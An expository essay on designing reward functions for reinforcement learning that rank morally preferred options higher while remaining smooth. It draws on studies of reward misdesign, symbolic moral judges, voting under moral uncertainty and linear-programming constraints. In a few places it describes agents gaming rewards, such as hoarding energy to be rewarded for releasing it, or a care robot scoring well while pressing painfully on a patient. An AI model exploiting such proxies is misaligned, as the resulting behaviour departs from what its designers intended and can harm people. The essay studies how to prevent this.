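# Generating reward functions that rank morally preferred options higher and stay smooth

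## What the task is and why rewards are generated by algorithm

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns to make the total as large as it can. It has no other information about what the designer wanted. If the formula gives a higher reward for a quick route through a crowded corridor than for a slow one around it, the agent learns the quick route.

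To generate a morally ordered reward, the designer first states which options are morally better than others. An algorithm then computes a reward function from that statement, so that better options score higher and the score still changes gradually enough for an agent to learn from it. The options can be actions, outcomes, whole runs of behaviour, policies or written answers.

The subject has no settled name. To survey the work on ethics, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, had to search under eight labels that researchers use interchangeably, from "artificial morality" to "value alignment". In the papers they kept, researchers changed the reward function more often than any other component (22 papers, against 8 for the policy), but few teams tested their work in a setting that another team had used. Many of the useful techniques come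 from other fields: reward design, preference learning (fitting a score to people's comparisons) and motion planning, which computes paths for robots and vehicles. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tabulate the differences in vocabulary. For example, the "return" that reinforcement learning maximises corresponds to the "cost" that motion planners minimise.

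### States, policies and returns

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example called Hungry Thirsty, adapted from earlier work. The agent lives on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some squares. At each of 200 steps it moves, eats or drinks. It becomes thirsty at random, with probability 0.1 per step, and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and the agent is hungry on every step that does not follow a meal. The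 state consists of the agent's position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so the simplest reward function gives 1 for each such step and 0 for the rest.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "If thirsty, go and drink; otherwise go and eat" is a policy, and here it is the best one. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted:

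G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Because outcomes vary by chance from run to run, learning algorithms search for the policy with the highest expected return. A single step's reward matters only through what it adds to that total.

### Ordering constraints, and a courier with three routes

An ordering constraint requires one named option to score higher than another. If trajectory A is morally better than trajectory B, the constraint is G(A) > G(B), where G is the return. If the options are policies, the constraint applies the same inequality to their expected returns from the start state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) writes tasks in this form, with equalities for options that ought to tie. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defines a human-aligned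 reward function as one that adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories.

A total order ranks every pair of options as better, worse or tied, while a partial order leaves some pairs unranked. A hospital's managers may agree that blocking a fire exit is worse than delivering late but have no agreed view on whether startling a patient is worse than scraping a wall. A reward function gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A reward function computed from a partial order therefore also ranks the pairs that the order left unranked. When several reward functions satisfy all the constraints, choosing one also decides how those pairs are ranked.

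Suppose now that a courier robot carries samples across a hospital and can take one of three routes.

| Route | Task value | What it does on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 expected collisions with people |
| Second | 8 | Blocks an emergency exit once |
| Long | 5 | Breaks no rule |

The moral order of the routes is long, then second, then fast. Two constraints are enough to specify it, long above second and second above fast, because together they imply long above fast. Task value alone reverses this order, giving 10 to the fast route, 8 to the second and 5 to the long one. A courier trained on task value would therefore learn the fast route, which is morally the worst of the three, and a better learning algorithm would make it learn that route more reliably.

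A designer can easily score three fixed routes 3, 2 and 1, from most to least preferred. But a real robot has a continuum of paths, speeds and stopping places, and it has to find the good ones by trial and error.

### Three kinds of smoothness

Smoothness refers to three different properties, each of which a designer wants for a different reason. Smoothness across options means that similar options receive similar scores, so a small sensor error or a slight swerve does not turn a good score into a terrible one. Smoothness along a trajectory means that reward changes gradually from step to step instead of arriving all at once, so the agent can tell which of its steps helped. Smoothness of the training objective means that expected return changes gradually and informatively as the policy's parameters (its adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network) change. This matters because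 training works by making small adjustments to those parameters, and the changes in expected return show which adjustments are improvements.

A reward can have one of these properties and lack the others. If a courier is rewarded only on delivery, with a little less for each extra minute, similar completed routes score alike, but every step before the last earns nothing. The training objective, expected return, is an average over chance, so it can vary continuously with the policy's parameters even where the reward itself jumps. But it can still be too flat to learn from. If an untrained courier reaches the laboratory once in a million attempts, small changes to its parameters barely move the average, so training has no useful signal. Knox and colleagues describe the same difficulty for driving, where much of the value of a trip depends on whether the car arrives, minutes or hours after the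 decisions that mattered. Reward therefore both defines the task and provides the "bread crumbs" by which an agent learns to do it, a distinction Abel and colleagues take from earlier work.

Moral rules draw sharp lines, so ranking options correctly conflicts with keeping the reward smooth. When the courier waits near the emergency exit, moving its stopping place by a centimetre can put a wheel in the space that must stay clear. If the rule about exits has absolute priority over speed, every stop on the clear side must score above every stop on the blocked side, however much time the blocked stop saves. As long as speed still counts among stops that the rule treats equally, this order requires a sudden drop in score at the line, so no continuous score can keep it exactly. The designer must give up either some exactness near the line or some smoothness at it.

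*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward design, describes a similar conflict in ordinary engineering, where no moral rules are involved. Rewards range from those that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer meant to those that are faithful to it but given too rarely to learn from, such as a flag for task completion.

### What happens when people choose the numbers

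Designers traditionally choose rewards by guessing. They write down a few rewards and penalties, train an agent, watch it, change the numbers and train again.

Knox and colleagues examined what this produces in autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 publications, studied 10 of the reward functions closely, and could estimate the return of an imagined trajectory for 9 of them. Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. In 7 of the 9, the crashing car earned the higher return. This happens when a reward function penalizes collisions too lightly, so that the reward for completing half the journey outweighs the penalty for crashing.

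The two reward functions that passed then met a harder test, which asks at what risk of crashing driving becomes no better than staying put. That is the probability of success p at which

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose parking scores 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −10. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but driving has the same expected reward as parking at p = 0.5, when there is one crash for every successful trip. Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would score driving above parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, but the gap is large enough that neither caveat changes the conclusion. The test also applies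 to the courier, because its 0.2 collisions are an expected value, and a reward can rank "collision" below "no collision" and still penalize the risk far too little.

Penalising collisions lightly can help early in training. If the penalty is heavy from the start, an agent that drives badly may correctly learn to stay parked, and then it learns nothing more. Knox and colleagues argue that the leniency belongs in a separate, temporary reward that fades as the driving improves, leaving only the intended reward at the end. Adding rewards in this way is called reward shaping, and one form of it, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping. Knox and colleagues studied 8 of these 13 closely, and none of the 8 separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. Researchers described in correspondence how they designed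 the rewards for 8 papers, and in all 8 cases they had tuned the weights or terms of a linear reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then tested 5,196 reward functions on the Hungry Thirsty task in a larger grid, where each function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. They trained ten agents on each function and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new rankings had little relation to the old ones, with correlations (Kendall's τ, where 1 is the same order and 0 no relation) from 0.04 to 0.12. Changing the learning algorithm could have an even larger effect. One reward function averaged 232,055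 on the task measure with one algorithm and 107 with another. A designer who tunes a reward function by watching an agent is therefore partly tuning it to that agent's settings.

Next they gave the task to 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, for an hour each. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain reward of 1 per step without hunger, but 97% of participants added something to it, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the intended one. The share of valid submissions dropped from 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners to 47% when they were as far apart as possible. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had described this pattern six years earlier in *Inverse Reward Design*: designers make a reward work in the training scenarios they have in mind, and the same reward misleads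 in a new one.

The most common cause of failure was scoring each state by how good it is to be in, which 83% of participants did. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to hungry only, −0.35 to thirsty only and −1 to both. The best policy under those numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 a step. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart. By rough arithmetic that ignores the discount, a successful trip to the food earns 0.3 on each of nine steps out, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of nine thirsty steps back. That totals 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. A reasonable-looking ranking of states therefore produces an absurd ranking of policies. When a reward is built from a moral ranking, the ordering constraints have to hold between returns, meaning the rewards accumulated over time, but only 30% of participants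 mentioned accumulation at all.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. That figure deserves less weight, because participants counted as overfitting if just one of their discarded functions clearly beat their final choice under any one of three algorithms. The study covers only one toy task, but a reward for a hospital corridor would have many more numbers to set than the toy's four.

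When the numbers stand for moral costs, the arbitrariness is harder to excuse. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical drone's penalty for a minute's delay should be −10 and not −50. The courier shows how much can hang on such a choice. Charge 10 per collision, and the fast route scores 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8, still well above the long route's 5. Charge 50, and it scores 0. Nothing in the figure −10 would have warned the designer. In 90 gridworld experiments on disaster relief, wildlife disturbance and emergency medicine, Rigley and colleagues compared rewards that a programmer had set by hand with rewards taken from published mathematical models in each domain. Results for the hand-set rewards varied widely with the numbers chosen. The models did better on average, although the best hand-set reward sometimes matched or beat them, and a single programmer supplied all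 the hand-set numbers, so the case for the models is weaker than the case against guessing. (They also write that the experts in Booth's study needed about four attempts to design an effective reward. Four is how many the experts tried, and most of them still failed.)

Shi and Knox describe trial and error as still common among experts. Language models now do much of this work by writing candidate reward functions as code, reading a report on the agents trained with them, and revising. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the results typically far surpass human-written rewards. But the process still needs a way to evaluate the agents, usually a benchmark score or another model's opinion of a video. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies passed 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the study's two human raters, both of them authors, found all 9 unnatural.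 A simulated care robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Automating the trial and error of reward design still leaves open what standard a candidate reward should meet. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. If the specification is written as an explicit ordering, a program can compute with it, and a designer can test a candidate reward against each constraint before training any agent.

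## Writing the moral preferences down as an ordering

A real robot has too many possible routes for its designer to rank one by one. The designer therefore needs a format in which a short statement can rank many options, including options nobody has thought of yet. Formats differ in how many options they cover and in how many moral questions the designer must answer in advance.

### Formats for the ordering

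The simplest format divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and requires every acceptable policy to score above every unacceptable one. It fits permissions and prohibitions well, and nobody has to decide which of two permissible policies is better. But it leaves the unacceptable policies unranked, so a courier that has never kept an exit clear gets no signal that blocking it once is better than ten times.

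Comparing pairs of trajectories is easier for people, because someone who watches two recordings of the courier can say which run was better without being able to state a rule. But a recording shows only what happened, not what could have happened. The fast route has 0.2 expected collisions per trip, so at least four recordings in five show no collision, and those trips look excellent. A designer who cares about the risk has to compare policies instead of single runs.

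A ranked list of rules covers every route at once. The courier's rules might be, in order, to avoid collisions, keep exits clear and be quick. In a lexicographic order, a lower rule counts only when all higher ones are tied, so this list ranks the long route first, the second route next and the fast route last. One benchmark's norms are ranked lists of this kind, called Morality Chains. Rules about the sequence of events need a richer notation, such as temporal logic. The designer must rank every rule against every other, and the priority is absolute, so a route with 0.001 fewer expected collisions outranks one that keeps ten more exits clear.

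A partial order lets the designer leave some rules unranked against each other. In motion planning, a set of rules ordered this way is called a rulebook. A partial order can also rank kinds of good. *Différentiation des modalités du Bien* (Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot, 2023) starts from a doctor who can either save one patient or give chocolate to eleven. Saving the patient scores 10 for human life and 0 for the pleasure of chocolate, while giving out the chocolate scores 0 and 11. A utilitarian sum ranks the chocolate higher, and however high the doctor scores a life, giving chocolate to enough patients will outweigh it. Under Pareto dominance, one action ranks above another only if it is better on some good and worse on none, so neither action ranks above the other here.

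In the method of Gervois and colleagues, the designer can give some goods precedence over others. One action is better than another if it does better on at least one good, and every good on which it does worse ranks below some good on which it does better. If life ranks above chocolate, the doctor treats the patient. Gervois and colleagues prove that the resulting preference is asymmetric and transitive, so it has no cycles. Precedence is still absolute, and adding up eleven small pleasures to get 11 is a moral choice made before the comparison starts.

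Suppose the courier's designer puts both collisions and exits above speed but does not rank them against each other. Under this rule, the long route beats both alternatives, but the second and fast routes are incomparable, because the second is worse on exits and the fast one is worse on collisions. The second route ranks above the fast one only if the designer also declares that collisions take precedence over exits. Otherwise, their order depends on the choice of reward function.

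Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, attach the moral information to single steps. The designer lists moral values and marks each one as positive (prudence, honesty), negative (greed) or neutral. Each transition between states promotes a value, demotes it or has no bearing on it. Counting these gives four totals: good caused, harm caused, good undone and harm repaired. The best policies are those that first minimise

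harm caused − harm repaired + ε · harm repaired, with 0 < ε < 1,

and then, among the policies that tie on this, do the most good. Because of the ε term, repairing a harm never quite cancels it, so breaking something and mending it is worse than leaving it whole.

The example has three policies. Red does 3 units of good and 2 of harm. Green does 2 of good and 2 of harm, and repairs 1. Blue does 2 of good and 1 of harm. The harm scores are 2 for red, 1 + ε for green and 1 for blue, so blue is best and red is worst, although red does the most good. Ranking by harm first is a deliberate choice, meant to rule out harm as a means to a greater good. But the counting is crude. All values have the same importance, a lie that ruins someone counts the same as a lie about the weather, and a designer who lists both "greed" and "selfishness" may count one fault twice.

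### Rules, judges and corrections

People can supply the preferences by comparing options, stating rules, or correcting the agent case by case. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a design for case-by-case correction in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. Their agent delivers parcels across a narrow bridge and can knock people off it into the water. Its rules link facts to duties, so it must wait if someone is on the bridge and rescue anyone who is drowning. When duties conflict, the agent follows the one with higher priority, which here is rescue. If neither has priority, it picks one at random. When the agent violates a duty, a moral judge (a person or a program) tells it what it should have done and why, and the agent revises its rules. Baum and colleagues use the rules to block actions and do not convert them into a reward. They leave testing the design to later work.

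*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter of Chaput's thesis, converts rules into rewards for simulated households, offices and a school that share an electricity grid. Four judging programs each represent one value: affordability, environmental sustainability, inclusiveness or security of supply. In one version, each judge applies logical rules to label every component of an action moral, immoral or neutral. Buying more than 100 watts, for example, counts against independence from the national grid. The judge's score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels, or 0.5 if all are neutral. A judge that labels one component moral and two neutral scores the action 1, and a judge that labels one moral and two immoral scores it 1/3. The reward is the average of the judges' scores, which for these two is 2/3.

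The other version uses arguments for and against an action, some of which defeat others. For example, an agent might learn to hoard energy at one step to be rewarded for giving it away at the next. The designer can then add the argument "it hoarded a moment ago", which cancels the reward. A regulator can read a list of arguments more easily than a formula.

Rules of this kind produce a coarse reward, as Chaput acknowledges. Suppose a rule approves of consumption up to 10% above the average. An agent that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% has improved, but its reward stays the same, so it has no incentive to continue. A formula that subtracts reward for each unit above the limit would give the agent a higher reward at 12% than at 20%. Fuzzy logic or weighted arguments might make the threshold more gradual.

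Merging the judges' scores can also damage the ordering. An average lets an agent neglect one value and make up for it on the others. Taking the minimum prevents this, but if one judge can never give more than 0.2, the reward stays at 0.2 however much the agent improves elsewhere. Chaput instead draws one judge's score at random, with a probability proportional to its distance from 1. But the expected reward can then fall when the agent improves on one value and does no worse on the others. If two judges give 0.2 and 0.7, the expected reward is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 1.1, or about 0.34. If the second score rises to 1, that judge is never drawn and the expected reward falls to 0.2.

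In the simulations, agents trained on the argument-based rewards all reached average rewards above 0.9 out of 1. Inclusiveness reached only about 0.5 with the logical rules. These figures measure success by the same reward the agents trained on, so they show that agents can learn from symbolic judgements but give little evidence of whether the judgements are right.

### Taking the values from a domain model

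Specialists in some fields already have formulas for what matters morally there, and Rigley and colleagues built their modelled rewards from such formulas. In each of their three cases, a drone crosses a 20-by-20 grid. They made five grids per case, with random start and finish points. On each grid they trained one agent with a modelled reward and five with successive hand-set rewards, for a total of 90 experiments. The modelled reward is 50 for reaching the finish and, on every other step, μ(s′), the domain model's value for the square the drone enters.

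| Case | μ, the modelled value of a square | Best hand-set reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | Predicted deaths × people affected × damage costs, minus the highest such product on the grid | 10 for a badly hit "hotspot", 100 for finishing, −1 otherwise | The model beat the hand-set average on 4 of 5 grids for total damage relieved and on 3 of 5 for damage relieved per square. On some grids the best hand-set reward beat the model. |
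| Wildlife | Minus the gap between a predator–prey model with the drone and one without it | −50 for scaring animals away, 10 for finishing | The modelled agent disturbed no wildlife on any grid. The hand-set agents disturbed significantly more. |
| Cardiac arrest | Patient's expected survival, minus the highest survival on the grid | −1 per square | The model beat the hand-set average and equalled the best hand-set reward. |

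The cardiac case answers the question of whether a minute's delay should cost 10 or 50. The medical model gives the chance of survival as

survival = 0.549 · t^(−0.584),

where t is the number of minutes until the defibrillator arrives. A delay from one minute to two costs about 18 percentage points, and a delay from nine minutes to ten costs about 1. No fixed penalty per minute matches both.

The curve also makes the reward smoother, since a slightly longer detour always gets a slightly larger penalty. Some of the hand-set rewards subtracted a fixed amount for every ten or twenty seconds of delay, so many different squares got the same score before it jumped. Rigley and colleagues call the modelled rewards more granular. The extra detail did not improve on the best hand-set reward here, because the task was only to find the shortest path, and −1 per square is enough for that. The detail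 helped most with wildlife, where the ecological model placed the disturbance in different squares than the programmer's simple penalty did.

The comparison favours the models, because the measures of success came largely from the same formulas as the modelled rewards. It tests how well a reward meets a standard the designer has already accepted. The disaster formula also contains moral choices. It multiplies deaths, people affected and money lost, on the paper's stated assumption that the three are equally important. Predicted damage costs also rise with a region's GDP, so wealth strengthens a region's claim to aid.

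A technical adjustment can change the ordering even when the model is sound. Rigley and colleagues subtract the highest value on the grid from every square to stop the drone from circling over valuable squares to collect reward. Suppose the highest value is 10. A route through three squares worth 8 each relieves 24 units of damage and scores −6 before the bonus for finishing. A route through six squares worth 6 each relieves 36 units and scores −24. The first route gets the higher reward, but the second ranks higher on the study's measure of total damage relieved. This may be one reason why hand-set rewards sometimes won in the disaster case.

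### When moral theories disagree

A domain model supplies amounts once people agree on what matters. Often they don't. A utilitarian theory counts all harms alike, while many deontological theories treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. A designer might have 60% confidence in the first kind and 40% in the second. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, call these degrees of belief credences. If both theories scored actions in the same units, the reward could be the weighted sum

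R = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂,

where C is a theory's credence and W its score. But nobody knows how to convert between the units. If the designer writes one theory's scores in units a million times smaller, its numbers become a million times larger and it decides almost everything, although its ranking is the same as before.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose voting, where each theory's influence depends on its credence, not its scale. They test two methods on gridworld versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander.

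In Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and has a limited number of votes. An agent whose theory has only a slight preference still has every incentive to cast all its votes, so in a single decision the theory with the higher credence wins, however large X is. When a further decision with unknown stakes follows, the agents save some votes and the stakes begin to affect the result. Nash voting also fails to select compromises. One test has three options: push a man onto the track, which utilitarianism scores −1 and deontology −4; divert the trolley towards two people, scored −2 and −1; or do nothing, scored −X and 0. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert, although that outcome is tolerable under both theories.

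Variance voting divides each theory's scores by σ, their standard deviation across the available actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. With this method, the agent does divert when the credences are close. Once the values of σ settle, the method amounts to training on an ordinary reward function, a sum of the theories' scores weighted by C/σ, where C is the credence in each theory.

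Its flaw is that adding an option that no theory favors can change the result. Take a single trolley case with five people on the track. Utilitarianism scores diverting −1 and doing nothing −5, and deontology scores them −1 and 0. After rescaling, the gap between the two scores is the same size under both theories, so the theory with more than 50% credence decides. Now add a "doomsday" button, which utilitarianism scores −300 and deontology −10. Both theories rank it last, but it widens the spread of the utilitarian scores far more, so after rescaling utilitarianism needs about 89% credence for the trolley to be diverted. Ecoffet and Lehman found this shift in their experiments, but the button did not affect Nash voting.

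They connect these flaws to Arrow's theorem, which implies that no deterministic voting rule can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid giving one voter all the power. They do not recommend one method over the other, and their tests are small. If a designer uses variance voting, the moral weights depend partly on which disasters the robot could cause, including disasters it would never cause.

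### The objection that moral quality is not a quantity

A reward turns each of these orderings into numbers, and some researchers object to that step. Baum and colleagues argue that moral rewards presuppose that an action's moral quality can be quantified. The designer must also specify how that quantity combines with the agent's ordinary goals.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) distinguish goodness from rightness using metanormative theory, which studies the concepts that morality shares with other domains such as law and prudence. Goodness comes in degrees, but an action is either right or wrong. A reward also comes in degrees, so it can represent an amount of goodness but not rightness. Rightness depends on the whole policy, since an action is right if it belongs to the policy with the highest return.

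They add that a single moral reward can represent only one way in which an action is good. Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, which is why you owe your friend an apology. Once the reward adds everything into one number, you can no longer separate out the promise.

Drawing on virtue ethics, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that a single number compresses different values, hides the trade-offs between them and gives the agent an incentive to exploit whatever proxy the number measures. They would judge an agent by its lasting dispositions, such as whether it stays honest when dishonesty becomes advantageous.

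A designer can reply that a reward need not measure moral quality, as long as it reproduces the right verdicts. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for the courier's routes record an order without implying that the long route contains three units of goodness. This answers much of the objection from degrees. If the designer starts from a set of acceptable policies, the reward only has to score those policies above the rest.

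The reply weakens when chance is involved, because scores that rank the outcomes correctly can still get the risks wrong, as in the crash test for driving rewards. Suppose the courier can take the second route or try for the long one, with some risk of ending up on the fast one. If the long, second and fast routes score 3, 2 and 1, the gamble has the higher expected score when the chance of getting the long route is above one half. If they score 100, 2 and 1, a chance of just over 1% is enough. The verdicts that the scores have to reproduce must therefore include verdicts about risk.

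If preferences about risk satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, outcomes can be assigned numbers so that preferred options always have higher expected values. Absolute priorities violate one of these axioms. Suppose no risk to a life, however small, is worth taking for chocolate. If the life has value v and the chocolate has value c, both finite and positive, then taking the chocolate has the higher expected value whenever the risk is below c/v. A designer can avoid this by choosing the smallest risk that matters and making v large enough that even this risk outweighs the chocolate. There are also orderings of policies that no standard reward function can express, whatever numbers it uses.

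A reward function can reproduce moral verdicts without giving reasons for them. If an agent waits at the bridge because waiting scores higher, the score is the only reason it can provide, and investigators would want more than that after an accident. Knoks and Slavkovik favour systems that can explain an overall verdict by the considerations that contributed to it. A designer can provide some of this explanation by keeping the written ordering, and the reasons for it, alongside the reward. Chaput's lists of active arguments are a record of this kind, although they explain the reward and not what goes on inside the trained agent.

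The virtue objection also still applies, because a finite list of verdicts does not determine how an agent behaves in cases outside it. Two reward functions can satisfy every stated constraint and still lead to different behaviour when incentives change. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest testing for this by reversing the incentives or replacing the agent's partners and seeing whether its good conduct lasts. They also discuss a penalty for departing from a template of virtuous behaviour. They propose a research programme and report no experiments of their own. They leave open whether any such method can avoid turning its moral guidance back into a single reward, and suggest that the limitation may come from standard reinforcement learning itself.

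## Solving for a reward that satisfies the ordering

Once a designer has written the moral preferences as constraints, a program can calculate the reward, so nobody has to guess it. Abel and colleagues use a linear programme, which maximises one quantity subject to a list of linear inequalities. The unknowns are the rewards, one for each combination of state and action. The method works for finite environments if the designer knows the transition probabilities.

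### From an ordering to linear inequalities

The program first works out how often each policy does each thing. For a policy π, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

These discounted visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so the program can compute them before it has any rewards. To get the policy's expected return, it multiplies each reward by its visits and adds up the results:

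V = Σ R(s, a) · ρ(s, a) = R · ρ.

However complicated the policy is, its value is a sum of the unknown rewards with known weights. The requirement that policy A beat policy B is therefore a linear inequality:

R · ρ_A ≥ R · ρ_B + ε.

For trajectories, the discounted count of what happened in the run takes the place of ρ.

Without the margin ε, setting every reward to zero would be a valid but useless solution to the programme, because all policies would tie and a tie satisfies any "at least as good as" constraint. Abel and colleagues treat ε as one more unknown and maximise it. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the rewards reproduce the ordering. If it is zero, no reward function can, and the algorithm reports that. The rewards also need limits, such as −1 and 1, because doubling all the rewards doubles every difference between policies, so the margin could otherwise grow forever.

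The courier's three routes make a small programme. Let x be the reward per unit of task value, y the reward per collision and z the reward per blocked exit. The long route scores 5x, the second 8x + z and the fast one 10x + 0.2y, so the constraints are

5x ≥ 8x + z + ε and 8x + z ≥ 10x + 0.2y + ε.

With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest margin is 2.6, at x = −1, y = −1 and z = 0.4. The routes then score −5, −7.6 and −10.2, in the right order. But this reward penalises useful work and gives the courier 0.4 for blocking an exit, which the two constraints allow. The long route happens to have the lowest task value, so penalising task value is an easy way to rank it first.

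The designer has to add constraints that seemed too obvious to write down. If x must be at least 0.02 and neither y nor z may be positive, the solution becomes x = 0.02, y = −1 and z = −0.11, and the routes score 0.10, 0.05 and 0. A collision now lowers the reward by as much as 50 units of task value would raise it, and a blocked exit by as much as 5.5 units would. The margin is much smaller than before, but the reward is far better. A large margin on the listed options is no evidence that the reward will rank unlisted ones sensibly.

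### The size of the programme

The running time is polynomial in the number of constraints, N. Abel and colleagues estimate roughly N steps to compute the visits and N³ to solve the programme. But N can be very large. With 3 actions and 20 states there are 3²⁰ deterministic policies, about 3.5 billion, and a complete ranking must include all of them.

There is a shortcut when the designer only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable. The program compares the acceptable policies with their unacceptable neighbours, meaning those that differ from an acceptable policy in just one state. This is enough because an agent can improve any policy one state at a time until it is optimal. Starting from an unacceptable policy, that path has to pass through one of the neighbours before it reaches the acceptable set. Each step is an improvement, so the starting policy is no better than the neighbour,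 which the constraints already place below every acceptable policy. In the example, each acceptable policy has at most 40 neighbours. (The paper's own bound on the neighbours leaves out the number of states, but the total is still polynomial.)

A different device helps when the designer wants a particular policy to be optimal, or nearly so. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, add one unknown v(s) for each state and require, for every action,

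v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · (expected v of the next state).

Any v that meets these inequalities is at least as high as the best return available from each state. The program then requires the chosen policy's return to be within a stated distance of v at the start. This uses one inequality per state and action instead of comparing the chosen policy with every other policy.

Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard when rewards are restricted to a finite set of values, such as 0 and 1. This means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

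A designer can also look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their constraints in a single programme. This can fail even if each environment has a solution. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same two rooms and two actions. In the first environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch rooms". In the second, the meanings are reversed. The task is to take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2. This leads to room 1 in the first environment and room 2 in the second, and no single reward that depends only on the room can favour both.

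### Orderings that no Markov reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues use an example with two states and two actions to show that such a reward cannot express some orderings. In a moral version of their example, the courier shuttles between two junctions and at each one lets either patients (P) or staff (S) go first. The designer considers it fair to favour patients at one junction and staff at the other (PS or SP), and unfair to favour the same group at both (PP or SS).

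Let d₁ and d₂ be the discounted visits to the two junctions. They are the same for every policy, because the courier shuttles back and forth whatever it does. The values are

V(PS) = d₁R(1, P) + d₂R(2, S)

V(SP) = d₁R(1, S) + d₂R(2, P)

V(PP) = d₁R(1, P) + d₂R(2, P)

V(SS) = d₁R(1, S) + d₂R(2, S).

The fair policies, PS and SP, have the same total value as the unfair ones, PP and SS. That is, V(PS) + V(SP) = V(PP) + V(SS), because the same four terms appear on both sides. If each fair policy had a higher value than each unfair one, the left side would be larger, so no Markov reward can produce this ordering. The reward at junction 2 would have to depend on who went first at junction 1, which a Markov reward cannot do. According to Abel and colleagues, changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't solve the problem either.

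This failure has a counterpart in decision theory. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports Bowling and colleagues' result that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one further axiom about discounting. Independence, one of the four, requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Miura (2023) observes in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that sets of acceptable policies like this one violate this axiom. Preferring patients at junction 2 only if staff went first at junction 1 is a reasonable idea of fairness, but it violates independence.

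An ordering can also be impossible to satisfy because of states that the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in those states produce identical visits, so every reward gives them the same value. A designer may still care about the difference, for instance about how the courier would treat a fallen patient on a day when nobody falls. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express a related class of instructions, such as "always be able to return to the start", which concern what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

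Their results on combining objectives matter more for moral rules. They show that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies, including policies that choose at random, only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot reproduce lexicographic orders, rankings by the worst-scoring objective, or rankings that maximise one objective once another reaches a threshold.

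A lexicographic order that puts safety before speed fails for the same reason as the absolute priority of life over chocolate. For any finite weight on safety, randomly mixing policies produces some pairs whose difference in safety is too small to outweigh a gain in speed.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a reward can make any single policy optimal, provided that the policy is deterministic and does not change over time. They still ask for the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. I find that persuasive for a hospital robot, but ranking every policy is a very high standard. A designer who lists a few dozen policies can often find a reward that orders them exactly, even when no reward can produce the full lexicographic order.

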